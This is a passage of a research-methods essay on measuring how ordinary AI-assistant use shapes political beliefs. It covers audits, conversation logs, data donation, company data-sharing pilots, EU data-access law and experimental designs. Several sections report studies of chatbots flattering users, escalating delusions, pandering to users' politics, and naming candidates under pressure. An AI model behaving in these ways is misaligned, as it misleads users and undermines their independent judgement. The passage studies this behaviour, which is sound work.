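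The objection is plausible in principle. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had added to ChatGPT in the United States official information on voter registration, deadlines and polling places, compiled by the organisation Democracy Works. A test that sent questions only to the underlying model would presumably miss this information and could understate how accurate ChatGPT is for voters.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, measured the difference between the two interfaces directly. They held 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, half through the developer interface and half on ChatGPT's website. An AI model played a user drawn to conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudoscience, and research assistants graded each of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI's documentation described the developer versions as suitable for evaluating the models in ChatGPT,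 but the results differed:

- GPT-4o behaved much worse through the developer interface, with nearly twice as much flattery, escalation and similar behaviour as on the website. On the website, it referred users to outside help 40 times as often.
- GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse on the website.

Researchers therefore can't apply a standard correction to results from the developer interface, because the error can go either way. Timing matters too, because when Kirgis and colleagues retested the same developer version two months later, its behaviour had reversed. The study covers only 14 opening scenarios, and its two human graders agreed only moderately, so the exact ratios are uncertain. Still, its results are a good reason to test both interfaces on the same days.

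Testing the website is slow. The research assistants copied each message into ChatGPT by hand, which isn't feasible 2 million times a year. A practical compromise is to run the full audit through the developer interface and repeat a random sample of the questions on the public product. If the results differ, the researchers should rely on those from the public product.

Even a perfect test of the public product wouldn't show how often people encounter the answers it finds. NPR also ran its own test, in which five chatbots initially declined to say whom to vote for. When the tester claimed to be in a hurry or asked again, four of them gave lists of candidates to a liberal and a conservative character. OpenAI objected that the test was designed to elicit a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that people asked for advice on how to vote in about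 one in 10,000 American Claude conversations in one week of September, but it didn't say how many conversations there were. Outsiders would need records of real conversations to judge either company's reply.

### Who shares their conversations?

WildChat is the best-known public collection of such records. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, built it by giving people free access to ChatGPT on its website if they agreed to have their conversations logged. Bisbee and colleagues searched several hundred thousand of the conversations for users who described their own politics and found 39 liberals and 3 conservatives.

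WildChat's users are unusual in other ways. Bisbee and colleagues believe that many came to test the technology's limits. Many of those who returned seemed liberal in one conversation and conservative in another, which suggests that they were experimenting. People who know that researchers are recording them may also avoid certain subjects. It is unclear whether the assistant could use information from a personal account, as ChatGPT can with its regular users.

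Researchers can still use logs to check whether something found in a simulation also happens with real people. Bisbee and colleagues used 60 pairs of terms that mark a speaker's politics, such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker". After excluding requests to argue for one side, they scored the user's words and ChatGPT's words in each conversation from −1 (all liberal terms) to +1 (all conservative terms). Across 7,674 conversations, ChatGPT's score was 0.32 higher for each 1-point increase in the user's score. When they compared conversations by the same user, the figure was 0.42.

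Part of what Bisbee and colleagues interpret as pandering has a simpler explanation. Someone who asks about the "estate tax" will usually get an answer about the estate tax, because repeating the user's term is clear and polite. Using the same term doesn't imply sharing the user's opinion. The result shows that people with different politics read differently worded answers, which could affect their beliefs, but it does not show that ChatGPT made different factual claims to them.

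Data donation can produce a better sample. Researchers recruit people from a survey panel and ask them to download and share their past chats with an assistant. Most of these chats took place before the donors heard about the study, so the donors weren't changing their behavior for researchers. The chats come from the donors' normal accounts, and researchers can link them to the donors' answers about age, politics and beliefs.

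People who agree to donate their chats may still differ from those who refuse. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users discuss politics with an assistant, and only 15 percent of them donate their chats because the subject feels private. If 30 percent of the other 800 donate, 30 of the 270 donors will have discussed politics, or 11 percent, compared with 20 percent of all users. Weighting donors by age and education won't correct this if willingness to share depends on what the chats contain. In the experiment on X's algorithm, fewer than half of the participants shared even their usernames, which reveal much less than a chat history.

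Donated histories also have gaps. People can delete conversations before sharing them, and the files won't contain chats held without logging in or AI summaries in search results. Researchers can check for some of the bias by asking everyone in the panel, including those who refuse to donate, how often they discuss politics with an assistant.

Researchers also need many logs, because few conversations are about politics. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, which analyses figures released by Anthropic, puts the share at about half a percent of American conversations. At that rate, a thousand donors with 200 saved conversations each would provide about 1,000 political conversations, spread over all the year's political issues. That may be enough to describe political use in general, but too few would concern any one immigration law to study the answers about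 it.

### Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers

Companies have far more conversations than donors could supply. In August 2026, Anthropic described a pilot in which three outside groups studied how people use Claude: Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford University's Human Information Processing Lab, and the non-profit METR, which evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

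Outside researchers have studied how people use Claude without seeing any conversations. They wrote questions, such as what kind of guidance the user was seeking, and Claude answered them for each conversation in a sample. Software then grouped similar answers into categories, and the researchers received a description of each category and the number of conversations in it. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) sets out who controlled each stage.

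| Stage | What happened | Who decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partners, from February 2026 | Anthropic chose groups with expertise it lacked, with which it already had relationships | Anthropic |
| Questions | Each group proposed a study, and Anthropic's staff helped to phrase its questions for the tool | The researchers, subject to Anthropic's legal and privacy review |
| Trial run | Claude answered the questions about WildChat conversations, which the researchers could read for themselves | The researchers, who could then revise their questions |
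| Full run | Claude answered them about some 250,000 conversations per group, from April and May | Anthropic, which ran the analysis on its own servers and paid for it |
| Handover | Anthropic's staff read every category description and altered or removed some | Anthropic's Societal Impacts team |
| Analysis, about 60 days | The groups analysed the categories and wrote up their findings | The researchers |
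| Review | Anthropic checked the write-ups and asked for corrections to how they described its tool | The researchers, for findings and conclusions |
| Release | Anthropic published the same aggregate data that it had given the groups | Anthropic |

The contracts let Anthropic review the work for user privacy, its confidential information, information that could help people break its usage rules, and research accuracy. Otherwise, the groups could publish findings inconvenient for the company. The right to review accuracy goes further than Meta's right in 2020 to remove confidential or personal information. Anthropic says it used the accuracy review only to check how the write-ups described the study's methods, its tool and the data.

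Anthropic altered or removed 1.8 to 3.3 percent of the categories it reviewed for each group, covering 3.0 to 4.3 percent of conversations. It says it withheld descriptions of how users got around its safeguards and gave the researchers a reason each time. These shares are several times larger than the share of conversations about politics, so a company could remove every political category and still report that it had withheld less than 5 percent of the data. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, but outsiders would have no way to check.

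Anthropic also withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that poor phrasing had produced misleading categories. It may well have been right, because Claude will find a problem in every conversation if a question asks it to, however trivial the problem, and its descriptions can then make ordinary agreement with a user sound like flattery. Researchers normally catch such errors by reading some of the underlying text, which the Oxford group could not do. The trial runs did not fully solve this, because some questions that worked on WildChat's casual conversations produced misleading categories on Claude's.

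When Anthropic's staff first tested the tool, about 3 percent of conversations did not clearly fit their assigned category. That test covered only conversation topics. Nobody had validated the tool's judgements of how Claude behaved or how users felt, and Anthropic advises against citing the 3 percent figure for those. A study of political slant would depend on this kind of judgement, with Claude assessing its own answers, so the categories would not show any slant that Claude doesn't recognise.

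The privacy protections were strong. Specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the data and failed, although they did link one category to a popular open-source software project. But these protections also make the data unsuitable for studying beliefs, because each study used its own random sample, no one could follow a user over time, and the researchers could not connect a conversation to a survey answer. None of the groups studied beliefs. The Stanford group, for example, found that people handed Claude consequential tasks in over half of conversations. Anthropic says it would reconsider its privacy rules if it supported research that follows people over time.

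### What the companies' own figures show

OpenAI's main publication on the subject, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), covers far more people. Kirgis and colleagues cite its finding that 70 percent of consumer use was unrelated to work, and that this share had grown quickly over the previous year. They point out that independent evaluators have to take such reports at face value. The finding makes it more likely that ordinary use includes subjects on which people form opinions, but non-work use also includes recipes and holiday plans.

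*Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, July 2026) describes 15 million interactions with Gemini and Google's AI search. Its authors all work for Google. Free Systems notes that the figures are too coarse to isolate political uses.

Anthropic's regular releases are more detailed, and Free Systems' analysis of them shows what outsiders can learn. In April and May 2026, politics ranked 66th among 189 subjects of American conversations with Claude, tied with home furnishing. Nearly half of the political conversations produced an explanation, more than a fifth an analysis or summary, and only 3 percent advice or a recommendation.

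The labels can't support Free Systems' conclusion that people are not yet getting political advice from AI, because they record the main form of each answer, not whether it leans to one side. ChatGPT described a senator's record to Adam Johnson in detail but said little about the opponent. A labelling system of this kind would probably have recorded that answer as an explanation.

The figures are more useful for showing when people turn to assistants. In the eight states with enough data that held primary elections in May, the share of conversations about politics rose by about 0.1 percentage points, or 20 percent, compared with 22 states that voted later. Related subjects such as personal finance did not show the same rise. Eight states is a small sample, but of 210 subjects that Free Systems tested in the same way, only two increased more than politics. Researchers studying assistants and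 elections can therefore expect more political conversations during a campaign.

Small labelling errors could distort all these percentages. Suppose 1,250 of 250,000 conversations are political, and an automated system correctly labels 90 percent of them but also mislabels 0.5 percent of the rest as political. It will count 1,125 real political conversations and 1,244 false ones, making politics look almost twice as common as it is. Labelling can also undercount political conversations. Anthropic estimates that about 10 percent of conversations on Claude's website cover several topics, but its tool assigns each conversation to only one category, so a long discussion of a visa application that turns to immigration policy may not count as political.

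### What European law will let researchers request

The European Union's Digital Services Act lets researchers request data without waiting for an invitation. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which brings it under the Act's strictest rules. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain the consequences in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. The new obligations start to apply in January 2027, so researchers cannot use them yet.

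Article 40 of the Act provides two kinds of access:

- Under Article 40(4), researchers who have passed an official vetting process can request data for research on systemic risks, or on whether the company's measures against those risks are adequate. The risks include harm to elections, public debate, public health and the diversity of the media.
- Under Article 40(12), researchers without this vetting, including those at non-profits, have a right to data that is publicly accessible on the service.

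The right to public data is valuable for studying social networks, where millions of posts are open to everyone. It will probably help much less with ChatGPT, because almost all conversations with it are private. Research on beliefs will therefore depend mainly on Article 40(4). The non-profit AlgorithmWatch is already using that provision to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites.

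It is uncertain how much of ChatGPT the law will cover. The Commission based the designation on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU, but people also use ChatGPT without searching the web. A voter in Lyon might ask what a party proposes on pensions, which ChatGPT looks up, and then ask whether the plan would work, which ChatGPT answers without searching. The second answer may affect her opinion more, but OpenAI could argue that it falls outside the designated service.

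Vermeulen and Lemoine, who had argued for a designation of this kind in 2023, offer two replies to that argument. The first is that OpenAI must assess risks from systems related to its search engine, and the chat function could count as one. The second is that even if it doesn't, the design of the underlying model affects which sources ChatGPT selects and how it presents them, so the risk assessment should cover the model too. Even if either reply is accepted, researchers may not get the text of conversations. Many platforms read the Act's access rules narrowly in its first years, and OpenAI has a legitimate reason to protect private chats.

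The Act will also require OpenAI to publish a searchable record of the advertisements it shows in ChatGPT in Europe. Because advertising there is new, researchers would have a record from its early days, which they lacked for social media.

Access to data doesn't let researchers run experiments. Even with complete records of who discussed pensions with ChatGPT, they could only compare people who chose to ask with people who didn't. To find out whether ChatGPT changed anyone's mind, someone would have to randomly vary what people use or what it tells them. Article 40, as Vermeulen and Lemoine describe it, lets researchers request data that OpenAI holds, which might include the results of tests the company has already run. It doesn't let them require OpenAI to turn off ChatGPT's memory for half of its users or change its answers about pensions. To run such experiments, they need either OpenAI's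 cooperation, which researchers at MIT had for an earlier trial, or a design that works without it.

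## Which experiment would measure the effect of ordinary use?

Researchers can study ordinary use with at least seven designs. Most need little or nothing from the company behind the assistant, but they estimate different things.

| Design | What it estimates | What the company must do | Main threat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free or paid access for non-users and light users (onset) | The effect of starting to use an assistant, among people who start because of the offer | Nothing | Few people accept the offer, or the control group starts using assistants too |
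| Paid abstention (withdrawal) | The effect of some weeks without assistants, among users willing to give them up | Nothing | Earlier influence persists, and people find other AI |
| Assignment to different assistants | The difference between two products | Nothing | Both products may push beliefs the same way |
| Researcher-run client with randomised instructions | The effect of one kind of behaviour, such as agreeing with the user | Sell access to a model or release it publicly | People talk to it because they have to, and keep their own assistant |
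| Holding some users on an older model or setting | The effect of an update or feature | Run the experiment and share the results | Outsiders can't check who got what |
| Rollout by region | The effect of access in the places that got it first | Confirm the launch dates | Other events in one of the regions |
| Outages, bans and launches | The effect of a sudden loss or arrival | Nothing | The change is too brief, or reaches everyone at once |

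Researchers have already used most of these designs to study other outcomes, such as loneliness, programming and petition writing. Their experience shows what could go wrong in a study of beliefs.

### A month of assigned conversations

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran together. The team asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each person was randomly assigned to one of nine conditions, which combined three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Four of the eleven authors worked at OpenAI, and the team could give each voice its own instructions. The team measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on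 the chatbot and problematic use.

Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can compare versions of ChatGPT but can't measure the effect of using ChatGPT rather than no chatbot. Loneliness decreased slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the decrease.

The trial's best-known finding is that people who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This is not causal evidence, because the researchers randomised the kind of chatbot but let participants choose how long to talk, and their daily averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28. Suppose that half of them go through a break-up or lose a job during the month, which makes them 0.2 points lonelier and leads them to talk for 8 minutes a day, while the rest talk for 3 minutes and become no lonelier. Loneliness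 will seem to rise by 0.04 points for every extra minute, even if ChatGPT has no effect on anyone. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that can't correct for something that happened later.

Adjusting for time spent also weakens the comparisons that the team did randomise. At the same level of daily use, the voice groups were less lonely than the text group. But people used the text version for an average of 4.35 minutes a day and the engaging voice for 6.16. Someone who spends six minutes a day is typical of the engaging-voice group but unusually keen for the text group, so this adjustment compares different kinds of people. A study of beliefs should compare the groups as randomly assigned, however much each person used the assistant.

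Researchers who build the chat program themselves can change what the assistant says without the company's help. In *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat*, Bermudez Schettino, Dasmeh and Brinkmann (2025) offer a free program that puts a chat window inside a survey, connects it to a commercial or open model, and saves the conversations. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Some discussed personal problems every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and a control group had no chatbot. People with the sycophantic chatbot became 0.20 standard deviations less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one.

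Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came closer to measuring beliefs. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to an open model every weekday, half of them about emotional matters and half about UK policy debates. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it warmer or colder. After a month, people with the warmer versions believed more strongly that AI is conscious, by 4.9 points on a 100-point scale. In a parallel study, where people had a single conversation and answered the same questions a month later, the difference was 0.9 points. Judging from the published P values, the gap between the two estimates is at least twice its standard error. The researchers did not randomise people between the two studies, but the result is a good reason not to predict the effect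 of a month's use from the effect of one conversation.

Researcher-run clients are less realistic than the products people choose. Kirk and colleagues used a model far smaller than the leading ones, and their participants discussed assigned topics on a schedule. Choice may matter a great deal, since 55 percent of the 500 people who tried all three of Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbots wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

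### Paying people to start

An encouragement design could have shown the effect of longer use. In this design, researchers randomly assign an incentive to use the assistant, then let participants decide how much to use it. In an onset experiment, the incentive might be a free subscription and a small payment for each week participants use the assistant on at least three days.

To get from the intention-to-treat effect of the offer to the effect of using the assistant, researchers divide by the difference in use:

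effect on compliers = (average outcome with the offer − average outcome without it) / (share using with the offer − share using without it)

Compliers are people who would use the assistant with the offer but not without it. Suppose researchers make the offer to 10,000 of 20,000 people. Six months later, 52 percent of the people with the offer support an immigration bill, compared with 50 percent of the others. Weekly use of the assistant is 55 percent in the first group and 15 percent in the second. The effect on compliers is 2 / (0.55 − 0.15), or 5 percentage points. The uncertainty also grows by a factor of 2.5, so an interval from 0.6 to 3.4 points for the offer becomes 1.5 to 8.5 points for use.

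The result describes the 40 percent of people who are compliers. It does not apply to the 15 percent who would have used the assistant anyway, or to the 45 percent who ignored the offer. It also depends on several assumptions:

- The researchers made the offer at random.
- The offer clearly increases use. If it raised use by only 5 points, the formula would multiply every error by 20.
- The offer affects beliefs only by increasing use. Suppose the weekly reminders prompt people to follow the news, and this accounts for 1 of the 2 points. The true effect of the assistant is then 2.5 points, half of what the formula gives.
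- Nobody uses the assistant less because of the offer.
- One participant's use does not affect another's beliefs.

The incentive should affect beliefs only by changing how much people use the assistant. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 US elections, used paid quizzes to encourage participants to keep up with the content. Researchers have used similar payments to get Fox News viewers to watch CNN and people in China to read foreign news. A quiz about public affairs would work less well here, because the quiz itself would teach people about politics and steer them towards political questions. Paying participants for the days they use the assistant avoids this. It is also worth holding back part of each payment until the participant completes the next survey, as the 2024 experiment did with $5 of each prize, to discourage people from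 dropping out.

The formula also treats use as all or nothing. If the offer leads existing weekly users to use the assistant every day, part of the 2 points comes from them, and 5 points overestimates the effect on compliers. Researchers can instead divide by the difference in the average number of conversations, but they must assume that each conversation adds the same amount. Both methods require accurate records of use. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) gave students ChatGPT accounts and measured use from both account activity and the students' own reports.

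*Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, a research proposal, describes an onset experiment on political attitudes. It would divide 600 to 900 adults into three groups: one would get free access to an assistant for six months, another would get the same assistant instructed to present several perspectives, and the third would not get access. According to the proposal, control participants may use other AI tools, which would shrink the difference in use between groups. With at most 300 people per group, the experiment could detect only large effects.

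Non-users are becoming harder to find. Those who remain tend to be more pessimistic about AI than users are, and those who would start using an assistant for money may be unusual. Researchers can widen the pool by also recruiting people who use an assistant occasionally or only at work.

### Paying people to stop or switch

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that withdrawal experiments will become increasingly necessary as the number of non-users shrinks. They screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users, and 625 took part. For $40 a week, participants gave up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked ChatGPT's list of recent conversations, which also reveals use on a phone. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day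 group.

Of the people in the 14-day group who completed the final survey, 81 percent had gone without AI for the full two weeks. But 86 percent of the 14-day group completed the survey, compared with 74 percent of the one-day group. The one-day break was meant to prevent unequal dropout, as in the 2020 Facebook study. It probably failed because the 14-day group could earn a bonus of $80 and the one-day group $5.71. If the people who left the one-day group were unusually lonely, or unusually interested in politics, the groups no longer match. Paying everyone the same substantial amount for the final survey would reduce the problem.

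Two weeks is also very short for measuring effects on beliefs. If an assistant's influence halves every six weeks, two weeks without the assistant would reveal only about a fifth of that influence, and even less in people who keep the sources or habits they picked up from it.

Withdrawing one feature is easier than withdrawing the whole product. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) gave 1,065 people a browser extension for two weeks. For one group, the extension removed the AI summaries from Google's results and moved the links up to fill the space. Over 95 percent of this group noticed no change or were unsure, and they dropped out at about the same rate as people with ordinary Google. A third group had to use Google's conversational AI Mode for every search. Many of them left the study, and some installed other extensions to avoid AI Mode. People assigned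 an assistant they dislike may also quit or find ways around it. Google did not help with the study, but it had to approve the extension for its web store, so a company can sometimes obstruct even an independent experiment.

In a design similar to the experiment on X's feeds, researchers pay some participants to use one assistant for several months and others to use another. The comparison is useful only if the assistants give different answers. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes political quizzes given to seven chatbots. Most had not changed much as power shifted in Washington, with Grok the notable exception, so Grok and one of the others would make a promising pair. But if both assistants made their users more favourable to the same policy, the difference between the two groups could be zero, so the experiment also needs a group that isn't encouraged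 to use any assistant.

Researchers can also pay people to change a setting. Kirk and colleagues note that the major companies have begun to let users choose between a warm and a professional tone. Randomly assigning the tone would let participants keep using their usual product, although the company could remove the setting during the trial.

### Learning from a rollout

Companies often launch features in some countries before others. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) used such a delay on Change.org, a website where people write and sign petitions. In 2023 the site added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. Writers in the United States, Great Britain and Canada had full access from October 2, eleven weeks before writers in Australia.

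The researchers used a difference-in-differences analysis, subtracting the change in petitions in Australia from the change in the three countries with the tool over the same period. This works if petitions would have followed the same trend in all four countries without the tool. Nobody can observe those trends, but the four countries' trends had been parallel before the launch.

The tool made the median petition 54 words longer, from a baseline of 110, and made petitions more alike. Independent raters judged petitions from the period with the tool to be better written and more persuasive. But the share that received a comment within 30 days showed no sign of improvement, changing by −2.5 percentage points (−6.4 to 1.3). Raters' opinions of a text were a poor guide to what it achieved, and an audit of an assistant's answers could mislead in the same way.

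These figures measure the effect of access to the tool. Corpus and colleagues estimate that AI wrote just over half of the petitions in the countries that had it. Dividing the effect of access by one half gives an effect of about −5 points (−13 to 3) on petitions that used the tool. This calculation is valid only if the tool did not affect the other petitions. But all petitions compete for the same readers, so if many polished petitions arrived at once, those written by hand may have lost comments too.

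Before the full launch, Change.org spent 26 weeks testing versions of the tool on some of its users. Corpus and colleagues excluded the 82,504 petitions from this period because they did not know which users had the tool. Yet a company's own test could be the strongest design. OpenAI could keep a random 1 percent of ChatGPT's users on an older model for six months and survey them alongside the rest, without persuading anyone to start or stop using ChatGPT. Outside researchers would need to know which group each user was in, and the study would measure only the effect of the update.

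A rollout would work less well for beliefs than for petitions. On October 14, 2023, twelve days after the launch, Australia held a national referendum on an Indigenous advisory body, which could have shifted political opinion there for reasons unrelated to AI. Surveying more Australians would not separate the referendum's influence from any effect of AI. If opinion in each country drifts by about 2 points over eleven weeks, the difference between three countries and one has a standard error of √(2²/3 + 2²), or 2.3 points. Even with perfect surveys, an effect would have to exceed 6.5 points for the study to usually detect it. A company could largely solve this problem by launching a feature in 100 randomly chosen towns.

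People also get around regional limits. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) looked for traces of ChatGPT's style in scientific papers and found more of them in papers from countries where ChatGPT was officially unavailable.

Natural experiments are limited to changes that happen to have occurred. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT to study programmers, whose work on the website GitHub leaves a daily record. A similar study of beliefs would have needed a survey already under way before the ban, because beliefs leave no such record. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) compared courses in which AI could easily do students' work with courses in which it could not, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It is hard to think of a similar division for political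 beliefs, and the ChatGPT of 2022 has little in common with today's. An outage is too short to help, because at a half-life of six weeks, a day without the assistant would undo less than 2 percent of its influence.

### Compared with what?

Every design needs a comparison, and each choice answers a different question:

| Comparison | Question it answers |
| --- | --- |
| No information | Does consulting an assistant change beliefs at all? |
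| A web search | Should a person with a question ask an assistant or search? |
| A news article | Does the assistant inform people differently from journalism? |
| A conversation with a friend | What changes when people ask a machine what they used to ask each other? |
| Whatever people would otherwise do | How does the spread of assistants change what users believe? |

Short experiments can include several comparisons. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), a study of how people judge news headlines and images, randomly assigned people in three countries to a chatbot, a fixed explanation, a set of links or nothing. Comparing the chatbot with the fixed explanation helps separate the effect of conversation from that of receiving an explanation. In Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, over 4,000 Americans discussed a policy with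 one of six models, while a control group chatted with an AI about travel, which removes any effect of simply talking to an AI from the comparison.

It is now hard to compare AI assistants with search alone, because someone who searches instead of asking ChatGPT may still read an AI's answer. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites Google's report that more than 2 billion people see its AI summaries. These summaries appeared in about 42 percent of the searches that Agarwal and Sen recorded. When one appeared, people clicked on about 40 percent fewer ordinary results, according to updated figures in ProMarket. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) first sent participants to a simple search engine without AI summaries, but people in the pilot ignored it and went to Google. The study then used Google's "web" tab, which shows only links, and monitored the page for changes throughout the experiment.

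To measure the effect of ordinary use, a study should compare using the assistant with whatever people would otherwise do. Suppose an assistant raises knowledge of a bill by 6 points compared with doing nothing, and by 1 point compared with a search. If 60 percent of users would otherwise have searched and 40 percent would have done nothing, the effect on their knowledge is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 6, or 3 points. Forcing the control group to search, or to avoid the news, would accurately measure the assistant's effect relative to that one alternative, but not the effect of ordinary use.

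If the control group is unrestricted, researchers need to record what the assistant displaces. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* describes evidence that people search the web less once they adopt a chatbot. In the British election survey by Luettgau and colleagues, television was still the most common source of political information. Some participants in Zhao and colleagues' study asked relatives or coworkers the questions they would otherwise have put to ChatGPT. Researchers should therefore ask both groups how much they search, read, watch and talk about public affairs. They should not adjust the main estimate for the answers, because reading less news may be one way assistants change beliefs.

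### Model updates and stored memories

During a six-month trial, the company will probably replace the model behind the assistant at least once. The comparison is still randomised, but the estimate becomes an average over the effects of different models. If two assistants move their users 4 points apart for three months and an update then makes their answers identical, the average difference over six months will be about 2 points, even though it was 4 points before the update and about zero afterwards.

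Researchers can plan for updates to a public product even though they can't stop them. They can define the estimand as the effect of the product as sold between two dates, log every announced change, and survey people several times so that some surveys fall before each update. They can also randomise the week each person starts, so that when an update arrives, some people will have used the old model for months and others will use only the new one. Each starting group needs its own controls because the news also changes from month to month.

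Stored memories complicate a comparison most when people switch assistants. If researchers ask half of a group of ChatGPT users to stay and half to move to Grok, those who stay keep an assistant that may have stored details about their job, family and politics, while those who move start without any. Any difference in beliefs between the groups could then come from the products or from the lost memories. If everyone opens a new account, each person's stored memory starts empty and builds up during the trial.

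It would be better to leave memory on and randomly ask a fifth of the participants to turn it off. Switching it off for everyone would be simpler, but the trial would then no longer measure ordinary use. When Kirk and colleagues randomised memory in their client, people clearly noticed it, rating the chatbot's memory of them at 84 out of 100 with the feature and 33 without, but it had little effect on most outcomes. That may not hold for political beliefs, because an assistant that remembers a user's politics has more opportunity to adapt to them.

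### A protocol

The trial below combines an onset arm, an assistant-assignment arm and weekly audits. It takes nine months because starting dates are spread over three months and each person uses an assistant for six. Researchers can run it without any company's permission. Before it begins, they audit the main assistants and choose two, A and B, whose answers about public affairs differ substantially.

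1. Recruit new and regular users separately. The researchers use a survey panel to find people who use assistants less than once a week and people who use one most days. The 2020 experiments with Meta and the experiment on X covered only existing users, so neither could show what happens to newcomers.

2. Encourage new users to start. The researchers randomly divide them into three groups, which receive an offer to use A, an offer to use B, or no offer. People with an offer get a subscription and a weekly payment for using the assistant, on any subject they like. Everyone gets the same payment for surveys. Comparing both offers with no offer gives the effect of starting. Most of the 2020 experiments took something away, and would have missed any influence that outlasted the exposure.

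3. Continue for six months. If an assistant's influence halves every six weeks, this is long enough for 95 percent of the lasting effect to build up. If it halves every two years, only 16 percent will appear, but that is still four times as much as in the six weeks of the Facebook deactivation study.

4. Assign regular users to A or B. All of them open new accounts, and the researchers balance the groups by the assistant each person used before. On X, the participants who had to change feeds were slightly more likely to drop out than those who did not (22.7 percent against 20.9).

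5. Stop some of the payments. After three months, the researchers end the encouragement for a random half of the new users who had it, and keep surveying them. The X experiment lacked this step, so its authors had to infer that the effects would persist. Some people will keep using the assistant without payment, and the complier formula can allow for that.

6. Survey a friend. Before randomisation, each participant names someone they often talk to about the news. If the friends of people with an offer change their beliefs more than the friends of people without one, the assistant's influence is spreading. The 2020 experiments compared individuals and could not detect this. The friends must not be participants themselves.

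7. Randomise the starting week. A study of one fixed period can become a historical record as soon as the product changes, as happened with the chronological feed on Instagram.

8. Audit both assistants every week with a frozen test. Outsiders had no such record of Facebook's feed in 2020 and still can't date most of Meta's emergency changes.

The researchers freeze the audit by fixing the questions, simulated users and scoring rules before the first participant starts. They also score the answers with an open model stored on their own computers, because a commercial model could change during the trial and make an unchanged assistant seem to have changed. With 200 questions, 20 repeats and two assistants, the audit collects 8,000 answers a week, or 312,000 over nine months. The researchers can collect most of these through the developer interface, with spot checks on the public websites.

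Some simulated users should have left-wing views and others right-wing views, and some should keep the same account throughout so that the assistant can build up memories of them. An audit from an account with no history would miss the pandering that Bisbee and colleagues found. If A's answers about immigration change in the fourteenth week, the researchers can then check whether its users' opinions on immigration begin to change while those of B's users do not.

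## What should be measured, and how many people are needed?

An assistant could change what people know, how sure they are of it, or which problems they want the government to tackle first, and still leave their party loyalties unchanged. The surveys in a six-month trial should therefore measure at least six outcomes.

| Outcome | How to measure it | What a study could miss without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
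| Factual accuracy | Agreement with true and false statements | People who learn something, or come to believe an error, without changing their opinions |
| Confidence | How sure people are of each answer | Users who become surer but no better informed |
| Policy attitudes | Several questions about each policy, averaged into an index | Changes of opinion that leave party loyalty alone |
| Issue priorities | A ranking of problems for the government to address | A change in which subjects people care about |
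| Trust in sources | Ratings of assistants, newspapers, scientists and public agencies | Users who start to believe an assistant over a newspaper |
| Diversity of views | The spread of ratings and the similarity of written reasons | Users who become more alike, or more divided, around the same average |

In its British trial, the UK AI Security Institute measured the accuracy of people's beliefs by asking them to rate true and false statements from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). The false statements are essential because someone who has merely become more trusting will agree more with true and false statements alike.

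Studies should ask about confidence separately from knowledge. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, randomly assigned Americans to ChatGPT, Google or no help, and asked about crime rates and vaccine safety. The ChatGPT users learned more than people without help and were confident in what they had learned, but no more so than the Google users. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) also treats knowledge and confidence as separate results of a political conversation with an AI. If users answer 60 percent of questions correctly before a trial and 62 percent after it, while their average confidence rises from 60 percent to 80, they know slightly more but now overestimate their knowledge by 18 points.

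Studies should measure which issues people consider important, because using an assistant for practical tasks may change those priorities. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, information seeking, writing and document processing made up 89.5 percent of users' political messages. A woman who gets help with an appeal against a benefits decision may become convinced that the benefits system needs reform without having mentioned a party or a candidate, and a survey about candidates would miss that change.

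### Why party loyalty is a poor main outcome

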